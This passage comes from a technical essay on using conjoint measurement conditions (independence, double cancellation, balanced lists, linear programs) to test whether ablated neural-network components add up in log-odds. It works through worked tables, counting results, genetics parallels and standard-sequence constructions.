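If the components added on some scale, the lower trade-off would mean that A's step from off to half is larger than B's, and the upper trade-off would mean the same for the step from half to full. A's total step from off to full would then be larger than B's, and the whole trade-off would favor A. Because it favors B, no monotone rescaling of the output can make the table additive.

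A simple mechanism is enough to produce this order. Let A contribute 0, 2 and 3.5 to the log-odds at its three strengths, and let B contribute 0, 1 and 4. Let a later component add 2 more when A is at full strength and B is at half strength or above:

| Log-odds | B off | B half | B full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A half | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| A full | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9.5 |

These values have the ranks in the table above. If the later component added 1 instead of 2, the last two entries in the bottom row would be 5.5 and 8.5. The order of the nine cells would then be the same as if the later component did nothing, and the table would satisfy double cancellation. So double cancellation detects an interaction only when it is large enough to change the order of the cells, and it can miss an interaction of one logit.

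The experimenter also needs to test intermediate strengths. Without the half-strength row and column, only four cells remain, with ranks 1, 6, 5 and 9, and these have an additive representation. Intermediate levels for only one component would not be enough either, because every sorted table with two rows can arise from sums, however many columns it has. *Realizable Standard Young Tableaux* (Araujo, Black and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof of this.

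### A multiplicative table

It's easy to mistake a large interaction on the measured scale for a failure of this kind. Suppose instead that the output is a product, with A contributing factors of 1, 3 and 15 and B contributing factors of 1, 2 and 8:

| Output | B off | B half | B full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| A half | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| A full | 15 | 30 | 120 |

("Off" corresponds to a factor of 1 here, so switching a component off removes its effect without wiping out the other's.)

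In raw units, the components look far from additive. Turning B from off to full adds 7 when A is off and 105 when A is at full strength. But taking logarithms makes the table additive:

| Natural log of output | B off | B half | B full |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 0 | 0.69 | 2.08 |
| A half | 1.10 | 1.79 | 3.18 |
| A full | 2.71 | 3.40 | 4.79 |

Turning B from off to full now adds 2.08 in every row. Tversky (1967) notes in *A General Theory of Polynomial Conjoint Measurement* that, in general, a multiplicative model is equivalent to an additive one if all the values are positive.

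The ranks of this table are 1, 2, 5 in the top row, 3, 4, 7 in the middle and 6, 8, 9 at the bottom. They match those of the failing table except that 5 and 6 have swapped places. A wins the lower trade-off, the upper one and the whole one (15 against 8). The mixed difference for the four corner cells is 120 − 15 − 8 + 1 = 98, and taking logarithms removes all of it. In the failing table it is only 9.5 − 3.5 − 4 + 0 = 2, but no change of scale can remove it. The size of an interaction in raw units is therefore a poor guide to whether any scale will remove it.

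### Matching instead of ranking

Double cancellation has a version for exact matches, called the Thomsen condition. Writing "~" for equal output:

if (a, x) ~ (c, q) and (c, p) ~ (b, x), then (a, p) ~ (b, q).

The derivation is the same, with every "≥" replaced by "=". The condition suits experiments in which someone can adjust a factor until two outputs match. Johnston describes two dials, one for a pure tone's frequency and one for its intensity, and a listener who can only judge which of two tones is louder. The experimenter marks matched steps of loudness on both dials, much as with the sounds to the two ears. If the two factors add, all the tones on the same diagonal of the resulting grid must sound equally loud.

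A neural network is a convenient subject for this kind of test. The experimenter can multiply a component's output by any number between 0 and 1, and search for the value that gives a required log-odds. Take a network whose output is A + B + AB, where A and B are the two strengths:

1. A at 1 with B at 0 gives 1, and so does A at 0 with B at 1.
2. A at 0.5 with B at 0 gives 0.5, and so does A at 0 with B at 0.5.
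3. The Thomsen condition then requires A at 1 with B at 0.5 to match A at 0.5 with B at 1. Both give 2, so this network passes.

It passes because A + B + AB equals (1 + A)(1 + B) − 1, which is a product minus a constant. If the interaction term is A²B instead, the matches in steps 1 and 2 still hold, but the outputs in step 3 differ, at 2 and 1.75. Rescaling can remove the AB interaction but not the A²B interaction.

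Matching can detect small departures that a ranking misses. A ranking changes only when two cells change places, while a failed match is detectable once the two outputs differ by more than the precision of the search. However, the size of the gap in this example, 0.25, depends on the output's unit, so rescaling preserves only the fact that there is a gap.

### How hard the tests are to pass

One way to judge a test is to count how many arbitrary tables would pass it. The four cells of a two-by-two table can be ordered in 24 ways if none are tied. Neither component's effect reverses in eight of these orders, so a third of them pass independence. Exactly one effect reverses in another eight, and both reverse in the last eight, as in XOR.

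For nine cells there are 9! = 362,880 orders, and independence is much more demanding. An order satisfies it exactly when we can rearrange the rows and columns so that the ranks rise along every row and down every column. Mathematicians call a sorted table of this kind a standard Young tableau. Araujo and colleagues give the formula for the number of them with m rows and n columns:

(mn)! × ∏ j!/(n + j)!, with the product running over j = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

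For three rows and three columns, this is 362,880 × (1/6) × (1/24) × (2/120) = 42. Each sorted table corresponds to 36 orders, because the rows and the columns can each be arranged in six ways. Independence therefore allows 1,512 orders, about 0.4% of the total, and rules out the rest.

Double cancellation then rules out six of the 42, which we can count by hand. Suppose A wins the lower and upper trade-offs but loses the whole one, as in the table that failed. Leaving out the two corner cells that are always lowest and highest, six of the remaining seven cells must come in this order, from lowest to highest:

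1. A off, B half
2. A half, B off
3. A full, B off
4. A off, B full
5. A half, B full
6. A full, B half

The only cell left to place is the middle one, with both components at half strength. It must rank above the first two cells in the list and below the last two. It can therefore go just before the third cell, between the third and fourth, or just after the fourth. That gives three tables:

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
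|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell before the third | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 4, 7 | 5, 8, 9 |
| Middle cell between third and fourth | 1, 2, 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 8, 9 |
| Middle cell after the fourth | 1, 2, 5 | 3, 6, 7 | 4, 8, 9 |

Exchanging the roles of A and B gives three more tables that fail. The other 36 sorted tables pass, and all of them have additive representations. Michell (1988) showed in *Some problems in testing the double cancellation condition in conjoint measurement* that independence and double cancellation together are sufficient for a three-by-three table to have an additive representation.

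The figure of 99.6% makes independence look like the severe test and double cancellation like an afterthought. I think that would be the wrong lesson for networks, since nobody expects a network to order its outputs at random. If two components both push toward the right answer, turning either of them up will usually raise the log-odds, and the table will come out sorted for reasons that have little to do with addition. Among sorted tables, six in seven pass double cancellation. A pass on a single three-by-three table is therefore weak evidence for a sum, while a failure of either condition is conclusive if the ranks are right. (How sure one can be of the ranks when measurements are noisy is a separate, statistical question.)

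Data that follow another rule can also pass as additive. Nygren describes a 1979 study by Emery and Barron, who generated error-free tables with three factors and ran the standard checks on them. All 20 additive tables passed as additive, but so did six of the 36 tables built from the rule A × (B + C) and 21 of the 36 built from A + (B × C).

### What counts as a test

Double cancellation has the form "if these two comparisons hold, then so does a third". In 22 of the 42 sorted tables, the same component wins the lower and upper trade-offs, so both premises hold. In the other 20, A wins one and B wins the other, so the condition as stated doesn't restrict the whole trade-off. Researchers used to call these cases "no-tests" and leave them out of the count.

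Michell argued that in a complete table these cases are really acceptances, because any two of the three trade-offs can serve as premises. Suppose A wins the lower and whole trade-offs and B wins the upper one. The upper and whole results mean that B's step from half to full is larger than A's, but A's total step is larger than B's. A's step from off to half must then be larger than B's, so A must win the lower trade-off, which it does. If B wins the whole trade-off instead, the lower and whole results together require B to win the upper one, which it does. Every sorted table without ties therefore either confirms double cancellation or violates it.

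The same reasoning shows why one test per three-by-three table is enough. There are 36 ways to assign the three levels of each factor to the letters in the condition. Thirty of these can't fail if independence holds. The other six all hold or all fail together, because they place the same restriction on the three trade-offs and differ only in which trade-offs are the premises and in which direction they run.

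The reported failure rate depends on which tables are counted. Six failures are 14% of all 42 sorted tables, but 27% of the 22 in which the stated premises agree. Nygren, writing before Michell, used the narrower count. In simulated three-by-three-by-three tables that were random except for satisfying independence, between 5% and 15% of the "possible" tests of double cancellation failed. Nygren warned that failure rates of 10% to 15% should not make researchers too optimistic about an additive model, since many nonadditive tables would do as well.

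### Larger tables

A larger table contains many three-by-three tables, one for each choice of three levels from each factor. With n levels of one factor and m of the other, their number is

[n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6] × [m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6].

A four-by-four table has 16 non-trivial tests of double cancellation, and a five-by-five table has 100. These tests overlap, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. *A Basic Set of Cancellation Violating Sequences for Finite Two-Dimensional Non-Additive Measurement* (Ng, 2023) notes that a single failure rules out an additive representation of the whole table. A table that passes every test may still lack an additive representation, because larger tables must also satisfy cancellation conditions that combine more than two inequalities.

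A pass is much more informative when the factors have more levels. In simulations by Arbuckle and Larimer (1976), which Nygren summarizes, the chance that a random table satisfied double cancellation became small as rows and columns were added. Araujo and colleagues prove that, among sorted tables with at least three levels of each factor, the share with an additive representation tends to zero as the table grows. An experimenter who has already run components at off, half and full strength can therefore get a considerably harder test by adding quarter and three-quarter strength. This requires 25 cells instead of nine for each pair of components.

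## All the conditions for a finite table, and for components that are only on or off

Once a factor has more than three levels, a table can pass independence and every test of double cancellation and still have no additive representation. Suppose component A has three levels and component B has four, and the twelve outputs rank as follows, from 1 (lowest) to 12 (highest):

| Rank of output | B at 1 | B at 2 | B at 3 | B at 4 |
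|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| A at 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| A at 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 12 |

The ranks rise along every row and down every column, so independence holds. Any three of the four columns form a three-by-three table. In each table, A has the larger effect in either the lower or the upper trade-off and B has the larger effect in the other, so double cancellation holds too.

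Now suppose the outputs did come from a sum. Four of the comparisons would then tell us about the sizes of the steps between levels:

- A at 2 with B at 1 beats A at 1 with B at 2 (3 against 2), so A's first step is larger than B's first step.
- A at 2 with B at 2 beats A at 3 with B at 1 (5 against 4), so B's first step is larger than A's second step.
- A at 3 with B at 3 beats A at 2 with B at 4 (11 against 10), so A's second step is larger than B's third step.
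- A at 1 with B at 4 beats A at 2 with B at 3 (9 against 8), so B's third step is larger than A's first step.

A's first step would have to be larger than itself. Double cancellation does not detect this contradiction because each test uses only three levels of B, and deriving it requires all four.

### Balanced lists

To state the general condition, we put the higher-ranking combination on the left of each comparison. A list of comparisons is balanced if every level of every factor appears as often on the left as on the right. The four comparisons above are balanced because A's levels are 2, 2, 3 and 1 on the left and 1, 3, 2 and 2 on the right, and each of B's levels appears once on each side.

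If an additive representation exists, the two sides of a balanced list have the same total, because they contain the same terms. A single strict inequality would make the left total larger, so every comparison in it must be a tie. Independence is this condition for lists of two comparisons, and double cancellation is a case with three. Longer lists give further conditions, and a list may repeat a comparison.

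Dana Scott and Amos Tversky both showed in 1964 that these conditions are also sufficient, so an order on a finite table has an additive representation exactly when no balanced list contains a strict inequality. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, states the theorem for any number of factors, without requiring every pair of combinations to have a known order. An experimenter who has run only some of the combinations can therefore apply it to the comparisons available.

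### No checklist covers every table size

*Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement* (Scott and Suppes, 1958) had already shown for a closely related problem that no fixed limit on the length of the lists to check, such as four comparisons, is enough. That problem concerned judgments of differences, such as whether two sounds differ more in loudness than two other sounds do.

Their example has ten objects in a row. The four gaps between neighbors in the first five equal the four gaps in the last five, but in a different order. The total distance across each group should therefore be the same, yet the observed distance across the first group is smaller, so no numbers can reproduce the observations. But if we leave out any one of the ten objects, suitable numbers exist for the other nine, so a condition that refers to only nine objects at a time can't detect the problem.

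Scott and Suppes built larger examples of the same kind. These show that no finite list of conditions works for every number of objects, if each condition is a claim about all choices of a fixed number of objects. They left open whether a finite list could work if some conditions also required certain objects to exist. Conditions that require objects to exist would be less useful to an experimenter, since whether they hold can depend on which objects are in the experiment.

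Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Nontransitive Decomposable Conjoint Measurement*, note that finite tables of combinations, when they can be any size, also require infinitely many cancellation conditions. They call the resulting system "hardly interpretable and testable". For components that are only on or off, Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, prove that no finite list of general conditions is enough. Their proof uses examples that Peter Fishburn published in 1997. For every number of components n ≥ 6, Fishburn found an order whose shortest contradiction uses n − 1 distinct comparisons.

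A computer can check all the conditions for an experimenter's particular table at once, without listing them. The complaint about testability would be fair if someone had to go through the conditions one at a time.

### Checking every condition at once

Treat the number for each level as an unknown. We can set one level of each factor to zero, because adding a constant to all of a factor's numbers doesn't change the order of the sums. Then rank the combinations and write one inequality for each pair of neighbors in the ranking:

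sum for the higher combination − sum for the lower combination ≥ 1.

The difference only has to be positive, but we can require it to be at least 1 because we can multiply all the numbers by the same factor until the smallest difference is that large. A tie gives an equation instead of an inequality. We only need to compare combinations that are next to each other in the ranking, since the other comparisons follow by addition.

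This is a linear program, a standard problem of finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Software returns either a solution or a proof that none exists.

Take the earlier example in which A adds 1 to the log-odds, B adds 2, C adds 4, and a later component adds another 2 when A and C are both on. From lowest to highest, the eight combinations rank: none, A, B, AB, C, BC, AC, ABC. If a, b and c are the unknown contributions, the seven neighboring pairs give:

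| Comparison | Inequality |
|---|---|
| A above none | a ≥ 1 |
| B above A | b − a ≥ 1 |
| AB above B | a ≥ 1 |
| C above AB | c − a − b ≥ 1 |
| BC above C | b ≥ 1 |
| AC above BC | a − b ≥ 1 |
| ABC above AC | b ≥ 1 |

Adding the second and sixth inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so there is no solution. The software would return those two rows, "B above A" and "AC above BC", which form a balanced list. Together they show the failure of joint independence we found earlier by comparing columns.

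If the later component added only 0.5, AC would rank below BC. The sixth inequality would become b − a ≥ 1, the fifth and seventh would both become a ≥ 1, and the program would find a = 1, b = 2 and c = 4. The interaction would still exist in logits, but some monotone rescaling would remove it.

A failed program always yields a balanced list, and the reason is a result in linear algebra called the theorem of the alternative. Turn each strict comparison into a vector d with one entry for each unknown. The entry is 1 if that level appears only in the higher combination, −1 if it appears only in the lower one, and 0 otherwise. Let w be a vector of contributions. We want w · d to be positive for every comparison. According to the theorem, exactly one of these holds:

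- Some w makes w · d positive for every comparison.
- Some weights, none negative and not all zero, make the weighted sum of the vectors d equal to zero.

They can't both hold. If they did, the weighted sum of the products w · d would be both positive, because each product is positive, and zero, because the weighted sum of the vectors d is zero.

One of the two options must hold. If some weighted average of the vectors is zero, its weights satisfy the second option. Otherwise, let w be the weighted average closest to zero. If w · d were zero or negative for some comparison, moving w slightly toward that d would give an average even closer to zero, which contradicts the choice of w. So w · d is positive for every comparison, and w is a set of contributions that works.

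The last step is to turn the weights into a list. Because the vectors contain only 1, −1 and 0, we can choose fractions as weights and multiply them by a common denominator to get whole numbers. Each whole number is the number of times its comparison appears in the list. Because the weighted sum is zero, every level appears equally often on both sides, so the list is balanced. Ibeling and colleagues outline a similar proof of the theorem for orders on subsets. With ties, the argument is the same except that w must also satisfy the equations, and the list may use a tie in either direction.

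Ten components that are each on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations but only ten unknowns, one for each component's contribution when it is on. In a complete ranking without ties, the 1,023 inequalities between neighboring combinations imply the order of all 523,776 pairs. A modern solver can handle this small problem in much less time than it usually takes to run the network 1,024 times for every prompt.

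A contradiction can also be shown with few enough comparisons for a person to read. For orders on n on/off components, it never requires more than n + 1 distinct comparisons, although some may have to appear more than once (Conder and Slinko, 2004, *A Counterexample to Fishburn’s Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*). An experimenter with ten components would therefore need to re-examine at most eleven comparisons to see whether a failure is real.

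### How often arbitrary tables pass

Arbuckle and Larimer's counts and McClelland's 1977 counts show that an arbitrary two-way table is very unlikely to satisfy independence and double cancellation when at least one factor has more than three levels. Only one in 7,200 possible orders of a three-by-four table satisfies independence, and only one in 1,512,000 for a four-by-four table. Even fewer also satisfy the other conditions.

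Ablating useful components tends to produce sorted tables anyway, so the share of sorted tables that are additive matters more. Araujo and colleagues proved that this share tends to zero as n-by-n tables get larger. They also showed that the number of sorted additive tables without ties grows roughly like n⁴ⁿ, while the number of all sorted tables has an exponent that grows with n² rather than n.

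They also conjecture that every non-additive table of this kind contains a balanced list in which no cell appears twice. The list for the three-by-four table above is an example, with eight different cells in its four comparisons. If the conjecture is true, every non-additive two-factor table contains a contradiction without the repeated comparisons that the general theorem allows.

### Orders on subsets

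Most ablation experiments give each component only two levels, on and off, so double cancellation places no restriction on two single components.

With several components, the data have more structure than any of the two-by-two tables. A combination is the set of components that are on, and the experiment orders these sets. We can write ac for the combination with a and c on and everything else off.

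The mathematician Bruno de Finetti raised the same problem about probability in 1931. People can judge that one event is more likely than another without having numbers in mind. If each event is a set of possible outcomes, can we give each outcome a probability so that the event judged more likely always has the higher total? If we replace outcomes with components and "more likely" with "higher log-odds", this becomes the question of whether an additive representation exists.

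De Finetti proposed a condition. Let S, T and U be sets of components, where U has no members in common with S or T. Then

S ranks above T exactly when S and U together rank above T and U together.

This is joint independence for components with two levels, the condition that failed in the example with A, B and C.

A component that lowers the log-odds makes a negative contribution, which a probability can't represent. Swapping the names of the component's two states fixes this. Suppose a head adds −0.3 when it is on. Its contribution is then a constant −0.3 plus 0.3 whenever it is off. If we count the head as a member of the set when it is off, its contribution becomes positive, and the constant doesn't affect the order. An experimenter can find which components to swap by checking whether switching them on raises or lowers the output. If a component does both, depending on what else is on,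 independence has already failed and no swap will help. The linear program doesn't require swapping because its unknowns can have either sign.

### Why four components are safe

For up to four components, de Finetti's condition is sufficient. Conder and Slinko attribute this result to a 1959 paper by Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg. If there are no ties, we can check the result by counting.

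Label the components so that a has the largest effect on its own, followed by b, c and d, with each of them raising the output. De Finetti's condition lets us remove whatever two sets have in common, so the whole order follows from comparisons between sets with no shared members. Four components allow 25 of these. The labeling already settles 19. For example, ac beats bd because ac beats bc, which in turn beats bd. The remaining six are:

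- b against cd
- a against cd, bd, bc and bcd
- ad against bc

Most of the 64 patterns that six comparisons with two possible results each could give are inconsistent. The sets cd, bd, bc and bcd always rank in that order from lowest to highest, so comparing a with all four determines only its position among them, and there are five possible positions. If b ranks above cd, then a does too, which leaves four positions for a.

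If a beats bc, then ad must also beat bc. If a doesn't beat bc, ad may or may not beat bc. There are six possible patterns when b beats cd and eight when it doesn't, for a total of 14.

Each of the 14 patterns comes from some set of contributions. For example, with contributions of 10, 9, 8 and 4, ad ranks below bc (14 against 17), while with 8, 6, 5 and 4, ad ranks above bc (12 against 11) and the other five comparisons stay the same. Every order that passes de Finetti's condition has one of these patterns, so every such order is additive.

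### A contradiction with five components

De Finetti's condition is no longer enough with five components. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found an order on the 32 subsets of five elements that satisfies it and contains these four comparisons:

| Lower output | Higher output |
|---|---|
| d | ac |
| bc | ad |
| ae | cd |
| acd | be |

If each component had a contribution, adding up the four lines would give 2a + b + 2c + 2d + e in both the left and right columns. That sum would have to be less than itself, so no contributions can produce this order.

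It may seem strange that such an order can pass every comparison de Finetti's condition makes. We can see how by starting from a perfectly additive case. Let a, b, c, d and e contribute 4, 8, 5, 9 and 10. Among sets with no members in common, there are exactly four ties:

- d and ac both give 9.
- bc and ad both give 13.
- ae and cd both give 14.
- acd and be both give 18.

We now raise the second set in each tie by 0.01, and do the same wherever the same components are added to both sides of a tie. For example, abc must rise above bd because ac rises above d. No three sets share the same total, so each change separates one pair of sets without changing any other set's position. De Finetti's condition still holds because every copy of a tie breaks in the same direction, but the four directions together produce the contradiction in the table.

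There are 16 ways to break the four ties. Fourteen of them give an additive order, because slightly different contributions would break the ties in the same way. The other two, the one in the table and its exact reverse, are contradictory. Conder and Slinko call orders like these two "almost representable" because some set of contributions gets every comparison right except a few that it leaves tied.

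The outputs in this example are never more than 0.01 away from a perfect sum, yet no monotone rescaling can make them additive. A failed linear program therefore shows that an exact sum is impossible, but not that the departure from one is large. For this reason, an experimenter should also report the gaps in the measured outputs behind each line of the contradiction. If all the gaps are tiny, the sum may still describe the network very well, although the example also shows that ranks alone couldn't establish this.

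The contradictions also get longer as components are added. Fishburn showed that with five components, any order that passes de Finetti's condition but isn't additive contains a contradiction with four distinct comparisons. Conder and Slinko confirmed that five distinct comparisons are always enough for six components. Fishburn had conjectured that the number needed is always one less than the number of components, but Conder and Slinko constructed an order on seven components whose shortest contradiction has seven distinct comparisons, not six. Because the pattern is irregular, running the linear program is safer than checking conditions up to some chosen length.

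### Rank orders in genetics

Geneticists have similar data. A gene variant is either present or absent, a genotype is a set of variants, and the outcome is fitness, such as how fast an organism reproduces. Geneticists call interactions between variants epistasis. Fitness is often hard to measure precisely, but it may be fairly clear which of two genotypes is fitter.

Kristina Crona and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring genetic interactions from comparative fitness data*, a paper in the journal *eLife*, asked what the rank order alone can establish. For three variants, they looked at the three-way interaction

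f(abc) − f(ab) − f(ac) − f(bc) + f(a) + f(b) + f(c) − f(none),

where f is fitness. Four genotypes have a plus sign and four have a minus sign. If we can pair each minus genotype with a different plus genotype that ranks above it, the total must be positive, however large or small the differences are. There is an easy way to check this. Read the ranking from the top and make sure that the minuses never outnumber the pluses. If the pluses never outnumber the minuses, the total must be negative.

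Four pluses and four minuses can be arranged in 70 ways, of which 14 force a positive total and 14 force a negative one. So 40% of possible rank orders imply a three-way interaction. For two variants, the same method gives two-thirds of the orders, which are exactly the 16 out of 24 that violate independence.

Crona and colleagues applied their theory to data from HIV-1, the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax*, the fungus *Aspergillus niger* and a family of bacterial enzymes that cause antibiotic resistance. They found interactions among three or more mutations in all four systems. The method also works with some incomplete rankings, which is useful when some genotypes haven't been measured.

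An interpretability researcher could apply this method to a table of ablations, with log-odds in place of fitness, but it detects a narrower kind of failure than the linear program does. In the example with A, B and C, the three-way interaction is 9 − 3 − 7 − 6 + 1 + 2 + 4 − 0 = 0, so the order doesn't imply a three-way interaction. The order still has no additive representation, because A and C interact. Of the 40,320 possible orders on three on/off components, 60% don't imply a three-way interaction, but only 96, or about 0.24%, are additive. The linear program is therefore the right test for whether contributions add, and the genetic method helps identify which kind of interaction is responsible when they don't.

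### Getting more levels by grouping components

An experimenter who wants to use double cancellation needs more levels, and one way to get them is to group the components already in the experiment. If we split ten on/off components into two groups of five, each group has 2⁵ = 32 states. The 1,024 runs then form a 32-by-32 table without new measurements. This table contains 24,601,600 three-by-three subtables in which double cancellation could fail. A linear program with 62 unknowns checks all of them, along with every longer condition.

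The two-group table tests a weaker claim, that the behavior is the sum of the two groups' contributions, with any interaction allowed within a group. If that claim is false, the behavior can't be the sum of contributions from the ten separate components either. If it holds for the groups but not for the ten components, some components within the same group interact, and trying different groupings can help find them.

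This makes grouping useful for self-repair. In GPT-2 small, the primary name-mover heads and their backups interact strongly, so there is little reason to expect each head to make a fixed contribution. An experimenter could put all eleven heads in one group and test whether the group's contribution adds to that of another part of the network. The backups could then compensate for the primary heads without affecting the test.

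Grouping can also make an experiment smaller. The experimenter can switch off a group's members one after another in a fixed sequence, instead of using every state of the group. Switching off none, one, two or all three of the primary heads gives four levels, and switching off none, two, four, six or all eight of the backups gives five. The table then has 20 cells instead of the 2,048 needed for every combination of the eleven heads, and it still allows 40 tests of double cancellation. However, the results apply only to the chosen sequences.

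### Getting more levels by varying strength

The other option is to give a single component intermediate strengths, for example by multiplying its output by 0, 0.5 and 1. This is the only way to apply double cancellation to two individual components, because grouping requires at least four components.

The additive model gives each strength of a component its own unknown number, so half strength need not have half the effect. A component's effect can depend on its strength in a very nonlinear way without making the model fail. The levels don't have to be strengths, since the theorem makes no assumption about how they are related. An experimenter could instead use a component's outputs from three different prompts.

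However, the number of runs grows quickly as strengths are added. Ten components have 59,049 combinations and 20 unknowns at three strengths each, and 9,765,625 combinations and 40 unknowns at five. Testing intermediate strengths is therefore practical only for a few components at a time, or for a sample of the combinations.

It is also unclear what an intermediate strength means inside a network. A head may never produce half of its usual output, just as it may never produce a vector of zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead moved gradually between a head's outputs on two prompts, so the two ends of the scale are real outputs, although the points between them may not be. If a contradiction appears only when the table includes intermediate strengths, the experimenter has ruled out a sum for the larger set of states, but a sum may still fit the on/off states.

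## What the fitted numbers mean

When an order passes every cancellation condition, the linear program returns a contribution for each component, but other contributions would usually fit the order too. Suppose three components, A, B and C, are each on or off, and the eight combinations rank, from lowest to highest, as none, A, B, C, AB, AC, BC, ABC. Contributions of 2, 3 and 4 for A, B and C reproduce this order, and so do 1, 100 and 100.5.

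The order still limits some ratios. If a, b and c are the contributions, it requires a < b < c and c < a + b, so c must be less than 2b. Removing C therefore lowers the sum by between one and two times as much as removing B does, and any ratio in that range fits. The ratio of C to A has no upper limit. An experimenter can find the range of c/b by setting b to 1 and solving the linear program for the smallest and largest possible c. Reporting only the solution that the software happens to return would overstate how precisely the data determine the contributions.

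Intermediate strengths can be even less constrained. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of six combinations, which we can apply to a component A at off, half or full strength and a component B that is off or on. From highest to lowest, the ranking is:

1. A full, B on
2. A half, B on
3. A full, B off
4. A off, B on
5. A half, B off
6. A off, B off

One of their solutions puts half strength a third of the way from off to full, and another puts it two thirds of the way. Any position between off and full works, because we can adjust B's contribution to match.

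This freedom matters when someone uses the numbers to predict untried combinations. Bouyssou and Pirlot also describe five rods, which an experimenter compares singly and in a few joined pairs. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 for rods 1 to 5 fit every comparison, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. The experimenter has not compared rods 2 and 3 joined together with rods 1 and 4 joined. The first set of lengths predicts a tie at 35, while the second predicts that rods 2 and 3 are longer, 33 to 32. The data support a prediction only if it follows from every set of numbers that fits them.

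### Only ties can fix the numbers

If a ranking has no ties, we can change any contribution slightly without reversing any comparison, so a strict ranking of two or more useful components never determines their ratios exactly. A tie, however, gives an equation. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* (Fishburn and Roberts, 1988) relates uniqueness in finite tables to sets of ties whose equations are linearly independent, meaning that none of the equations follows from the others.

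Three on/off components have three unknown contributions. The unit is arbitrary, so two independent ties are enough to determine them. If A ties with B, and C ties with A and B together, the contributions must be in the ratio 1:1:2.

The levels don't need to be evenly spaced. In the *Introduction* to *Foundations of Measurement*, Krantz, Luce and colleagues (1971) give an example in which each of two factors has levels worth 0, 1, 2 and 4. With each lowest level set to zero, there are six unknowns, so the table needs five independent ties. The table has five, including one between 4 on one factor with 0 on the other and 2 on both.

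Such cases are rare in small tables of on/off components. Fishburn and Odlyzko studied the equivalent problem for probabilities in *Unique subjective probability on finite sets* (1989) and found few uniquely determined solutions for small sets, though the number grows rapidly with the size of the set. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Comment on Peter C. Fishburn, The Axioms of Subjective Probability*, points out that making all the basic events equally probable is enough to fix the numbers, but he suspects that fully general conditions would be uninteresting.

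In a network, measured log-odds almost never tie exactly unless a component has no effect, so a table of ablations normally gives ranges for the fitted numbers. The experimenter has to create ties to get closer to single numbers.

### Adjusting one component to match another

Creating ties requires solvability, meaning that some level exists that makes two combinations match. *Symmetry, Scale Types, and Generalizations of Classical Physical Measurement* (Luce and Narens, 1983) states the full version: given any three of the levels a, b, p and q, the fourth can be found such that (a, p) ~ (b, q). Most networks don't meet this condition, because scaling a weak head between zero and full strength can't make up for removing a strong one.

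Restricted solvability is a weaker condition. For any fixed level of B and any target output, if one level of A puts the output above the target and another puts it below, then some level of A must produce the target exactly.

For the log-odds of a transformer on a fixed prompt, this is close to automatic. The network computes its output by adding, multiplying, exponentiating and dividing, and normalization layers include a small constant that prevents division by zero. The log-odds therefore change continuously as we scale a component, so if they are above a target at one strength and below it at another, they must match it somewhere in between, within the precision of computer arithmetic. The output can jump in models that send each token to only a few of many "expert" MLPs, because a small change in strength can alter which experts they use. Measures such as the number of correct answers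 also jump.

### Building a standard sequence

With restricted solvability, an experimenter can mark off equal steps on a component, as with the sounds to the two ears. Suppose we can set A and B to any strength from 0 to 1. Choose a fixed step in B, such as from 0 to 0.2, and proceed as follows:

1. With A at 0 and B at 0.2, record the output. Return B to 0 and raise A until the output is the same. This strength is A's first mark.
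2. Leave A at its first mark, set B to 0.2 and record the new output. Return B to 0 and raise A until it matches. This is A's second mark.
3. Continue until A reaches full strength.

Each new mark replaces the same step in B. If the components add, the distance between neighboring marks must therefore be the same on A's scale, and the marks form a standard sequence. We can then exchange the roles and use A's first step to mark off B. The results might look like this:

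| Mark | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | | 1.00 |

Removing A lowers the total by four steps, and removing B lowers it by five. Reducing A from full to half strength lowers the total by three steps, three times as much as reducing it from half strength to zero. Recording odds instead of log-odds would give the same marks, because any two outputs with equal log-odds also have equal odds.

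Full strength won't usually fall exactly on a mark. If it lies between A's fourth and fifth marks, A is worth between four and five steps, just as a rod may be between 480 and 481 millimeters long. A smaller step narrows the range. To halve B's step, find a strength s for A and a strength t for B such that:

- A at s with B at 0 matches A at 0 with B at t.
- A at s with B at t matches A at 0 with B at 0.2.

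The first match makes s and t worth the same amount, and the second makes their sum worth the whole step, so t is halfway. The proof of the representation theorem uses the same idea with finer and finer steps, and the functions f and g are the limits of the step counts.

However, marking off the steps doesn't prove that the components add. Here (2, 1) means A at its second mark and B at its first. In an additive representation, all pairs with the same total must match. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that the construction ensures only some of these matches. It makes (1, 0) match (0, 1), and it makes (2, 0) and (0, 2) both match (1, 1). At a total of 3, it makes (3, 0) match (2, 1) and (0, 3) match (1, 2), but it doesn't ensure that (2, 1) matches (1, 2).

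In the example, that final match compares A at 0.71 and B at 0.20 with A at 0.50 and B at 0.40. All four strengths are already fixed, so the two outputs could differ, but the Thomsen condition requires them to be equal. If this condition and independence hold across the whole grid, the counts give an additive representation of it.

### Steps that never cover the range

Counting steps also requires the Archimedean condition, which states that a standard sequence can't go on forever between two fixed levels. This rules out a case that Krantz and colleagues describe, in which any difference in one factor is decisive and the other factor only breaks ties. In that case, no number of steps in the tie-breaking factor could outweigh even the smallest step in the decisive one.

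An experiment can't refute this condition directly, because however many steps have failed to cover the range, more steps might cover it. In a finite table the condition holds trivially, because there are only finitely many levels. Krantz and colleagues add that refuting it may be possible if we can observe the rules that generate the order.

We can do this for a network, at least when its output is continuous. Suppose A's marks went on forever between strengths 0 and 1:

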